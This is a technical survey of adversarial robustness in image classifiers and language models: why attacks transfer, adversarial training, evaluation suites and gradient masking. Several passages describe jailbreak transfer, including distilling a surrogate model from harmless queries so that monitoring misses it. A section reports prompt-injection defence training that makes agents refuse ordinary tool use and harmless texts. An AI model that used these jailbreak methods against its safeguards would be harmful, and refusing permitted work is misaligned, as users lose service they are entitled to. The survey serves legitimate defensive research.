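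Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on small networks trained for this kind of task. They ran projected gradient descent and compared the changes it found with the predicted ones using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0.00. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input. In two dimensions, robust accuracy was 98.7% with one class per dimension and fell to 75.8%, 31.0% and 11.1% as that number rose to two, three and four.

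These results for toy networks are strong, but the evidence from image classifiers is weaker. The same team trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final scores. When they altered an image of a truck to make the network classify it as a car, the changes also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as the overlaps between the classes predicted. When the layer had two dimensions to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, and some attacks still succeeded. Interference between classes in that layer therefore can't explain most of what happens when the layer is wider, although interference in earlier layers might.

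Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial inputs to exist, but not necessary. Widening the final layer therefore won't eliminate them, but compressing a model may increase the risk. Even without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Defenders who compress a model or train it with a heavier penalty should test it again.

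### What adversarial training does to features

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attack should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They used a simple form of adversarial training that gave attacked inputs half the weight. The resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the resistant one had about half the average interference of the ordinary one.

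Vulnerability seems to depend on how a network arranges its features as well as how many it stores. Networks were less vulnerable when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the resistant networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

Nobody can yet count the features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's contents using a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of attack-resistant networks more accurately. This fits the theory, but something else about resistant networks might also make them easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis also counted about 351 active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network under projected gradient descent, compared with 126 on unaltered pictures. If a defender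 used this count to detect attacks, an attacker who knew could add it to the loss and search for an attack that activates fewer features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this to fragile features. He used the same kind of toy network but made 30 features strong and 70 weak by multiplying them by 6 and 0.2 respectively. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings he tried, while ordinary training dropped none in two of them. But the design made this outcome likely. In one of those two settings, the attacker's budget was roughly five times the size of an active weak feature, so keeping the weak features helped little under attack. The experiment shows that the two explanations can describe the same process, but not that they do so in real image networks.

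If vulnerability comes mainly from fragile patterns in the data, a larger network will keep using them. If it comes mainly from crowding, giving features more room or arranging them better could help, but Gorton and Lewis expect a hard trade-off because superposition lets a network store so much. Both explanations predict that a resistant network must give up some features that an ordinary one uses.

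### Why attacks transfer

In the small example, the altered input $(0.455, 0.545, 0.078)$ fooled a network that stored its third feature along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The attack would not transfer to a network that stored that feature in the opposite direction. There the same input would give $h = (0.40, 0.60)$, the same value as before the attack, because the change to the third feature would cancel the changes to the other two.

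For attacks to transfer, the features in the two networks must overlap in the same pattern, but the networks' internal numbers can differ. If one network is a rotated version of the other, with $V' = QV$ and $w'_c = Qw_c$ for a rotation $Q$, the best attack is the same, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity and drops out of $V'^\top(w'_k - w'_j)$. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the pattern of overlaps through the training data. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When all of them followed one cyclic pattern, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

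Real networks are often trained on similar data, so a defender should expect some attacks that fool one network to fool others. This makes adding a second filter less useful. Suppose that 5% of attacks get past one filter and 5% get past another. If the failures were independent, both filters would miss 0.25% of attacks. If 98% of the attacks that beat the first also beat the second, both would miss 4.9%, so adding the second filter would stop only another 0.1% of attacks.

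Gupta and colleagues found that attacks that change a model's internal representation directly are an exception, because they can fail to transfer between models. Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function, with the second network's internal representation rotated at random. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly, since the outputs are always equal. But when an attack adds a fixed vector to the internal representation, that vector usually points in an irrelevant direction in the second network. With $H$ internal dimensions, the share of the effect that carries over averages zero and typically has a size of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, which is 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions.

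Their experiments mostly agreed. Soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into a language model in place of word representations, generally failed to transfer between independently developed models but worked well between versions of one Llama model that the team had fine-tuned on different data. The internal representations of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Differences in internal representations may also explain why two earlier studies could not transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models. In the models Gupta and colleagues examined, a separately trained adapter converts the picture into the language model's internal representations, and each adapter does it differently.

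Attackers who work on inputs cannot rely on the proof, because it assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, and separately trained networks do not. The independent-feature networks of Stevinson and colleagues were all more than 95% accurate, yet almost no input attacks transferred between them. Defenders should worry mainly about attacks developed on a model that theirs descends from. A company that fine-tunes a public model should assume that attackers can use the original to prepare attacks, including internal ones. Attackers can use the internal ones only where the service lets them submit internal numbers, but text attacks need no such access.

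### Jailbreaks and shared representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied text jailbreaks across 20 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests into 10,329 prompts and drew ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another language model scored how much harmful help each answer gave, from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the ten scores to measure a jailbreak's strength on the model where an attacker might have developed it. They counted the jailbreak as successful on another model if any of that model's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

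Angell and colleagues measured how similar two models were by how often they agreed on which of 10,000 harmless prompts were most alike. When two models were similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not show that a model is safe from jailbreaks that work on another. The study measured transfer by how well jailbreak strength on one model ranked the prompts that succeeded on the other, so its results do not directly estimate how many jailbreaks will succeed.

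Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a "student" on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the model it had imitated, in all three pairs tested. The training may have changed the students in other ways too, so this does not isolate similarity as the cause. The method is still a practical attack, because someone who can only buy answers from a hosted model can use harmless questions to build a practice target, and monitoring for harmful questions would not catch them. Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters outside the model, which a defender can inspect and update independently. The earlier point about redundancy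 also applies to these filters, particularly if a filter is a fine-tuned copy of the model it protects.

Different jailbreaks of the same model also appear to have something in common. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examined vision-language models that refuse many harmful requests in plain text but comply when a picture is added. For one model, even a blank picture raised the jailbreak success rate by 28.13%. In the models' internal representations, harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed three distinct groups. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. The team concludes that the models detect the harm but the picture prevents the refusal.

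One study defined a "jailbreak direction" as the difference between the average representation of successful jailbreaks and that of refusals. The direction was computed from one collection of attacks, but it also distinguished successes from refusals in others, including requests that hid the harmful part in the picture and pictures made by gradient search. Harmless pictures caused almost no movement along it. Subtracting movement along the direction while the model ran made all three tested models safer with little loss of usefulness. This defence carries over to several attacks, perhaps because they all have to suppress the same refusal. But an attacker who knows the direction could look for a way around it, so the defence also needs testing with adaptive attacks.

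### Does a defence against one attack stop another?

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison for image classifiers. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. Besides norm-bounded changes, the attacks included shifts in colour, small displacements of pixels and distortions like those of JPEG compression. No model had trained on all of them. A model's score on each attack was its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a small network trained specifically against that attack, so a score of 100 means the two were equally accurate.

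The best average score across attacks was 67.76, but the best score for a model's worst attack was 3.30. Against at least one attack, every model did worse than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time on this task. Even these worst-case scores are lenient, because the attacker had to use the same attack on every picture. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to resist. Adding a million synthetic training pictures raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score, and longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score. A defender who looks only at the average could therefore choose a change that leaves the model just as exposed to an attacker who can choose the attack.

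A natural response to new attacks is to update a model whenever someone publishes one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). They started with a network trained against changes measured by Euclidean distance, then trained it further on spatial attacks, which displace pixels slightly. They also tested a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores from its scores on the unaltered picture. They proved that the size of these shifts limits how much the losses under two attacks can differ, so keeping the shifts small should help against both.

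| Training | Unaltered pictures | Euclidean attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean attack only | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% |
| Then spatial attack | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% |
| Euclidean attack only, with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% |
| Then spatial attack, with penalty | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% |

Without the penalty, the original defence gave almost no protection against the new attack, and training the network to resist that attack removed a third of its earlier protection. The penalty reduced both problems. It gave the network considerable resistance to the spatial attack before any training on that attack, so resistance to one attack can carry over to another.

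Training against one attack gives limited protection against others. In a wider test, networks trained against a single attack faced an attacker who could choose the most effective of 12 attack types for each picture. The highest accuracy with any of the penalties was 8.36%, which is below random guessing. After an update, an assessor therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new one, and should reserve some attack types that the developer has not trained against.

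### Which properties extend to backdoors

A backdoor resembles a universal perturbation in that one trigger works on many inputs, but the attacker has planted the weakness. The trigger is also a predictive feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, at least within the poisoned data, because it reliably occurs with the attacker's label. Li and colleagues use this comparison to criticise Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that a meaningless backdoor pattern can also produce the desired answer, so a feature's usefulness for classification proves little about whether it means anything.

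The other properties apply less well to triggers. A trigger can consist of a few large changes instead of many faint ones. For example, a white square of three by three pixels on a dark background changes 27 values by almost the full range, far beyond a budget of 8/255, so a norm-bounded test would never include it. The attacker also does not need interference between features, because the network can learn the trigger as a separate feature. Adversarial training with small changes would probably not disable such a trigger, because those changes can neither imitate it nor cover it up.

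Altered pictures and backdoor triggers also transfer differently between models. Two networks trained separately on clean data may be fooled by the same altered picture because they have learned similar features. A trigger should work only on networks that learned from the poisoned data or descend from one that did. Comparing the answers of two models from different developers is therefore a reasonable way to look for a backdoor, if the models share neither training data nor a parent model. It is much less useful for detecting altered pictures, which may fool both models in the same way.

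## Training a model to resist attack, and the price

Developers make a network resist altered pictures mainly by attacking it while it trains. Both explanations of vulnerability in the previous section imply that such a network must give up some features that help on ordinary pictures, so its clean accuracy should fall, and it nearly always does. The size of the drop depends on the task, the training data and the size of the network. It also varies a good deal with the normally trained network used for comparison.

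### Attacking the network during training

Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for parameters with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big].$$

Adversarial training looks for parameters that minimize the loss on pictures an attacker has altered to maximize it. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates both in turn. For each small batch of pictures, it runs projected gradient descent against the current parameters to produce altered versions, then takes one ordinary training step on those versions with the correct labels. It has to attack each new batch afresh because the parameters have changed. This typically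 makes adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019).

The worst picture depends on the parameters, so a training step that treats it as fixed might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that a small step against the gradient does lower it when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Real networks have kinks and real attacks are approximate, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

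They also found that the training attack has to be strong. Networks trained against the one-step gradient attack with a large budget learned to handle the few kinds of change it produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large, because it must correctly classify every allowed alteration of a picture as well as the picture itself. Very small networks that could learn the task from unaltered pictures assigned every picture to the same class when trained on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered a wide network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the trained network was 45.8% accurate against a twenty-step attack.

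### A dial between clean and robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that the network classifies correctly but the attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary. A network with 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.4% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 28.5%, so most of its failures under attack are on pictures it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

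Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} D\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x')\big) \Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for picture $x$, and $D$ measures how far two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures, and the second penalises any change in the probabilities within the perturbation set. The attack inside the second term searches for the picture whose probabilities differ most from those for $x$, so it needs no correct label. It has to start from a slightly shifted picture, because at $x$ itself the difference and its gradient are both zero.

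Increasing the weight $\beta$ improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.1 gave 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy. Increasing the weight to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it further to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

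With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached the 84.9% and 56.4% in the example above, and its robust accuracy was well above the earlier method's. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES can suffer from gradient masking under certain settings, so some caution is warranted.

### What data, size and computing add

By 2023 the record on CIFAR-10 was about 71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more resources would close the rest of the gap. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted the resulting loss with a formula of this form:

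$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The last two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. In the full version, $E$ and $B$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are, and more realistic ones lowered the loss at every budget.

The formula implied that the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of data. A network with less than a third of the parameters, trained with the same computing budget, beat it by about a point. A bigger run on 500 million images then set a record of 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

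Bartoldson and colleagues expected robust accuracy to level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors of the time. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, so their exact values deserve little weight, but the slow growth within the measured range is well supported.

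To see where the ceiling came from, three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the team's best network. Assuming the human testers would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or, in 39% of these cases, had produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, so invalid pictures account for some, but not most, of the measured failures. The human figure does not measure human robustness, because nobody had searched for changes that fool people.

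The 75.28% mentioned earlier is the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026. The network that achieved it has the same architecture as the 2024 record-holder, with an extra processing step added after training. The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, so progress has been slow by the standards of AI.

Work on small networks continues. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The module raised robust accuracy by 9.5 points against twenty-step projected gradient descent, but by only 3 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%, against AutoAttack. The smaller gain is the better one to quote because AutoAttack is the standard set of four attacks used to measure the recent records.

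Adding ordinary training data seems to help less than one might hope. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with one 13.4 points lower. At those rates, going from the smallest dataset to the largest corresponds to about the same reduction as one tenfold increase in model size. The benefit of data may be even smaller than this, because the larger datasets tended to go with the larger models. Careful data selection mattered too. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than models with roughly 155 times as much training data.

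These numbers cannot be compared with the CIFAR-10 records, because Zimmerli and colleagues used visible masks, corruptions and changes of style, and did not search for the worst change to each picture. Their tests measure something closer to reliability than to robustness, as defined earlier.

### How the baseline changes the price

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the clean accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 robust networks from the public ranking. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between these networks and three kinds of ordinary network: the best on public leaderboards, the median entry there, and one with the same or a similar architecture.

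| Test and attacker's budget | Robust networks | Against the best | Against the median | Against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The loss in accuracy is clearly larger on harder tasks, but it also varies by up to twelve points within a row.

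Which column is right depends on the question. For a company choosing a network to deploy, the alternative is the best ordinary one it can run. A researcher studying the effects of adversarial training needs an ordinary network with the same architecture and data. The median is the least useful because it depends on what people happened to submit, and the ImageNet leaderboard includes entries with accuracy as low as 38.1%.

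The choice of baseline can reverse the decision to use a robust network. If an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, the CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy makes fewer errors overall than the best ordinary network, at 99.5% clean accuracy, only when attackers send more than about 7.3% of the pictures. Against an ordinary network at 96.0%, the typical matched baseline, the threshold is about 3.1%. A service that expects 5% of its uploads to be attacks would therefore choose the robust network over the 96.0% network but not over the 99.5% one.

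Many of the matched baselines are also inexact. For 94 of the 184 matched networks, Bunzel had to use a related architecture because nobody had published the exact one's accuracy under ordinary training. The most robust network under the Euclidean budget has 95.51% clean accuracy, 0.17 points above its matched baseline, but that baseline is shallower and half as wide. It is 4.0 points below the best ordinary network. Exact matches alone give average losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points across the four tests. Some robust networks also had extra training data that their baselines lacked, which would make the true loss of accuracy from adversarial training larger than the matched figures suggest.

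### Is the trade-off inherent?

In the earlier example, cats and dogs differ in a faint texture that an attacker can reverse. Suppose the texture identifies the animal correctly in 97% of pictures, and the animal's shape, which no permitted change affects, does so in 90%. A model that relies on the texture has 97% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that relies on the shape has 90% for both. More training data would not help, because these percentages are properties of the pictures. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that likewise concludes that the trade-off is inherent and not a result of poor training.

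Zhang and colleagues offer another example, in which inputs are points on a line. The line is cut into strips as wide as the attacker's budget, and the strips alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier then has 0% robust accuracy, because the attacker can push every point into the next strip, while a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% with or without an attack. But the attacker's budget is too large for this data, since the altered point really does belong to the other class, like the frog repainted as a truck. The example therefore does not show that resistance to harmless changes reduces accuracy.

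On the opposing view, the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy comes from a shortage of data and capacity. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues add unlabelled pictures to the TRADES loss. An ordinary network labels these pictures, and the robust network learns to match those labels and keep its answers steady under attack. The extra pictures should bring the robust network's accuracy back towards that of an ordinary network.

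The records support this view up to a point. From the network of Mądry and colleagues to the current record, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 93.6% and robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 75.28%, with the later robust figure measured against a harder set of attacks. A good part of the early loss was avoidable. But some loss remains despite much more data and computing, and on CIFAR-100 the most robust network is still about 21 points behind the best ordinary one. The network that came closest to the best ordinary accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 test was 4.27 points behind, and it combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

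Some trade-off is probably unavoidable wherever fragile features carry information that robust ones lack. Its minimum size for real photographs is unknown, and the two-clue example cannot determine it because nobody has measured the example's percentages for photographs.

### Size, training and reasoning in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models resist attack better as they grow more capable. It covered models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, and added them to the end of the text.

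Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. Size helped more consistently in safety-trained chat models, where larger models refused harmful requests more robustly. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each training example.

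Their experiments with adversarial training fit that explanation. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing to reach the same level. Accuracy on clean texts usually held steady or improved, so the drop in clean accuracy familiar from image models did not appear, at least on these fairly easy tasks.

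The protection also weakened when the attacker moved the hostile tokens away from the end of the text. With the tokens nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. No model resisted reliably when the tokens came at the beginning. Attackers also gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing, although the advantage shrank in larger models.

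A developer can also try to make a model resist attack by using more computing when it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without any adversarial training, but there were important exceptions.

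*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models when the attacker could not access the reasoning. When the attacker could access it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely cause is that a longer chain contains more text in which harmful content can appear. Hiding the chain does not fully protect the model, because attackers may extract it or exploit the tools the model uses while reasoning. Anyone who claims that longer reasoning protects a model therefore needs to state whether the attacker can see or influence that reasoning.

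### When defence training breaks ordinary work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a mail program or a booking system. Agents read outside material while working, so developers train some of them to resist prompt injection. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested how this training affects an agent's ordinary work by giving 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks to small open models with and without three kinds of defence training.

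| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

StruQ uses markers to separate instructions from data, while the two versions of SecAlign train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The failures at the first step are striking because the agent has not yet read anything from outside. Models with StruQ mostly produced commands that the system could not parse, and models with SecAlign often refused to use their tools. Many repeated the same failure until they ran out of steps, which is why Mistral with SecAlign finished one task in a hundred.

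A model that failed at the first step could still complete the task, though. Llama with StruQ failed there more often than any other Llama model but completed 80.4% of its tasks. Meta SecAlign, which uses a slightly newer base model, lost only about one point, so the damage depends on how the developer trains the model. The models are also far smaller than today's leading ones, and Li and Zhao had inserted attack-like phrases into 30% of the tool outputs, which makes the tasks harder than normal office work.

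In a separate test, StruQ and SecAlign models refused between 25% and 71% of harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" and "override", while the undefended models refused none. The Llama versions also refused fewer attacks than undefended Llama did. This result is harder to interpret because the test counted only refusals as successes, so an agent that ignored a hostile instruction and carried on with its user's task would have counted as a failure.

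The single-question tests that developers often use would have missed most of this. Li and Zhao report that when the model answers just once, these defences typically reject over 90% of attacks, with a false refusal rate below 5%. For the email assistant discussed earlier, the drawback of a defence is the share of ordinary mailbox tasks that the assistant no longer finishes, and an assessor can only measure that by running whole tasks before and after the training.

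## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

The record robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 is only an upper bound, because a tester can search a perturbation set for errors but cannot check every picture in it. If each of 3,072 pixel values may move by up to eight levels in either direction, the set around one picture can hold $17^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 3,780 digits.

To assess a classifier, the tester first measures clean accuracy, then runs a standard set of attacks and checks for signs that they malfunctioned. Next, the tester designs an attack for the model's specific defence, combines the results image by image, and reports how much effort went into the assessment.

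Evaluation starts with clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, because an image it misclassifies without alteration is already an error, and because a defence can look strong while making the model unusable on ordinary inputs. For defences that refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the threshold for refusing gets stricter. They also recommend attacking a similar network that lacks the defence. If the attack fails there too, it probably has a bug.

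### AutoAttack

Many published evaluations were wrong because they used badly chosen attack settings. To avoid this problem, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite that needs no tuning.

One part, Auto-PGD, is an improved form of projected gradient descent. The ordinary version uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on that size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the attacker's budget, which can carry it across the whole perturbation set. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.

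This search uses the cross-entropy loss, which has a weakness that a defender can trigger by accident. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 2 and every other class a score of 1 or less. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 never changes an answer, but the other classes' probabilities become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack has nothing to follow. AutoAttack therefore runs Auto-PGD again with a loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

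$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The ratio loss divides the right class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change it. The suite uses a variant that pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class, and it tries nine wrong classes. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One defended network in the tests had 81.30% clean accuracy and kept 79.67% against the cross-entropy search, but only 41.16% against the search using the ratio loss.

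Whereas Auto-PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. It follows the gradients of the class scores and seems to work on some models that withstand other gradient attacks. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, completes the suite and is meant to catch models whose gradients are misleading to the other attacks. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps those that help.

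AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks with published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. One network with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy search and 35.82% under Square Attack, but 0% under each of the other two attacks. For adversarially trained networks, the drop from the reported figure was much smaller. The TRADES network from the previous section fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues fell by three points.

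AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. It is static, and *Auto-ART* mentions a later attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. It also covers only norm-bounded changes, so a good score is not evidence of robustness to the displaced pixels and colour shifts in MultiRobustBench.

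### Warning signs of gradient masking

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust, or because the model's gradient doesn't help the attacker find errors that are still there. The second case is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented as resistant to white-box attackers, all from one year's papers at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no useful gradient. Others drew random numbers, so that a gradient computed for one draw was wrong for the next, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

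They also listed five warning signs. Each one contradicts something that has to be true if the attack is working properly.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failed search |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Many steps should achieve at least as much as one, so the longer search has probably got stuck. |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has, plus the gradient, so the gradient must be misleading. |
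| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success | With no limit, the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else. |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | A directed search should not lose to 100,000 blind guesses. |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, and with it every error found there. |

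The comparison with black-box attacks exposed a fault in TRADES, which many researchers had used for years. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 ten times, changing only the random seed. In seven of the ten runs, the network's accuracy under ten-step projected gradient descent was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They give full results for one normal run and one masked run:

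| Run | Clean | Ten-step descent | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Developers often use ten-step descent to choose which version of a network to keep. Here they would have chosen the masked network, which is also more accurate on unaltered pictures but only about half as robust. Li and colleagues think the network overfits to the attack used in training and settles where gradient attacks can hardly change its scores. At times during training, it was more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The fault depends on the settings. At the same batch size and learning rate, it appeared in all ten runs with a TRADES weight of 1 and in none with a weight of 6. The network that lost only three points under AutoAttack had a weight of 6.

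A tester can also check directly whether a search has finished. If the attack has reached the picture $x^{(t)}$, the quantity to compute is

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \big(x' - x^{(t)}\big)^\top \nabla_x L\big(\theta, x^{(t)}, y\big).$$

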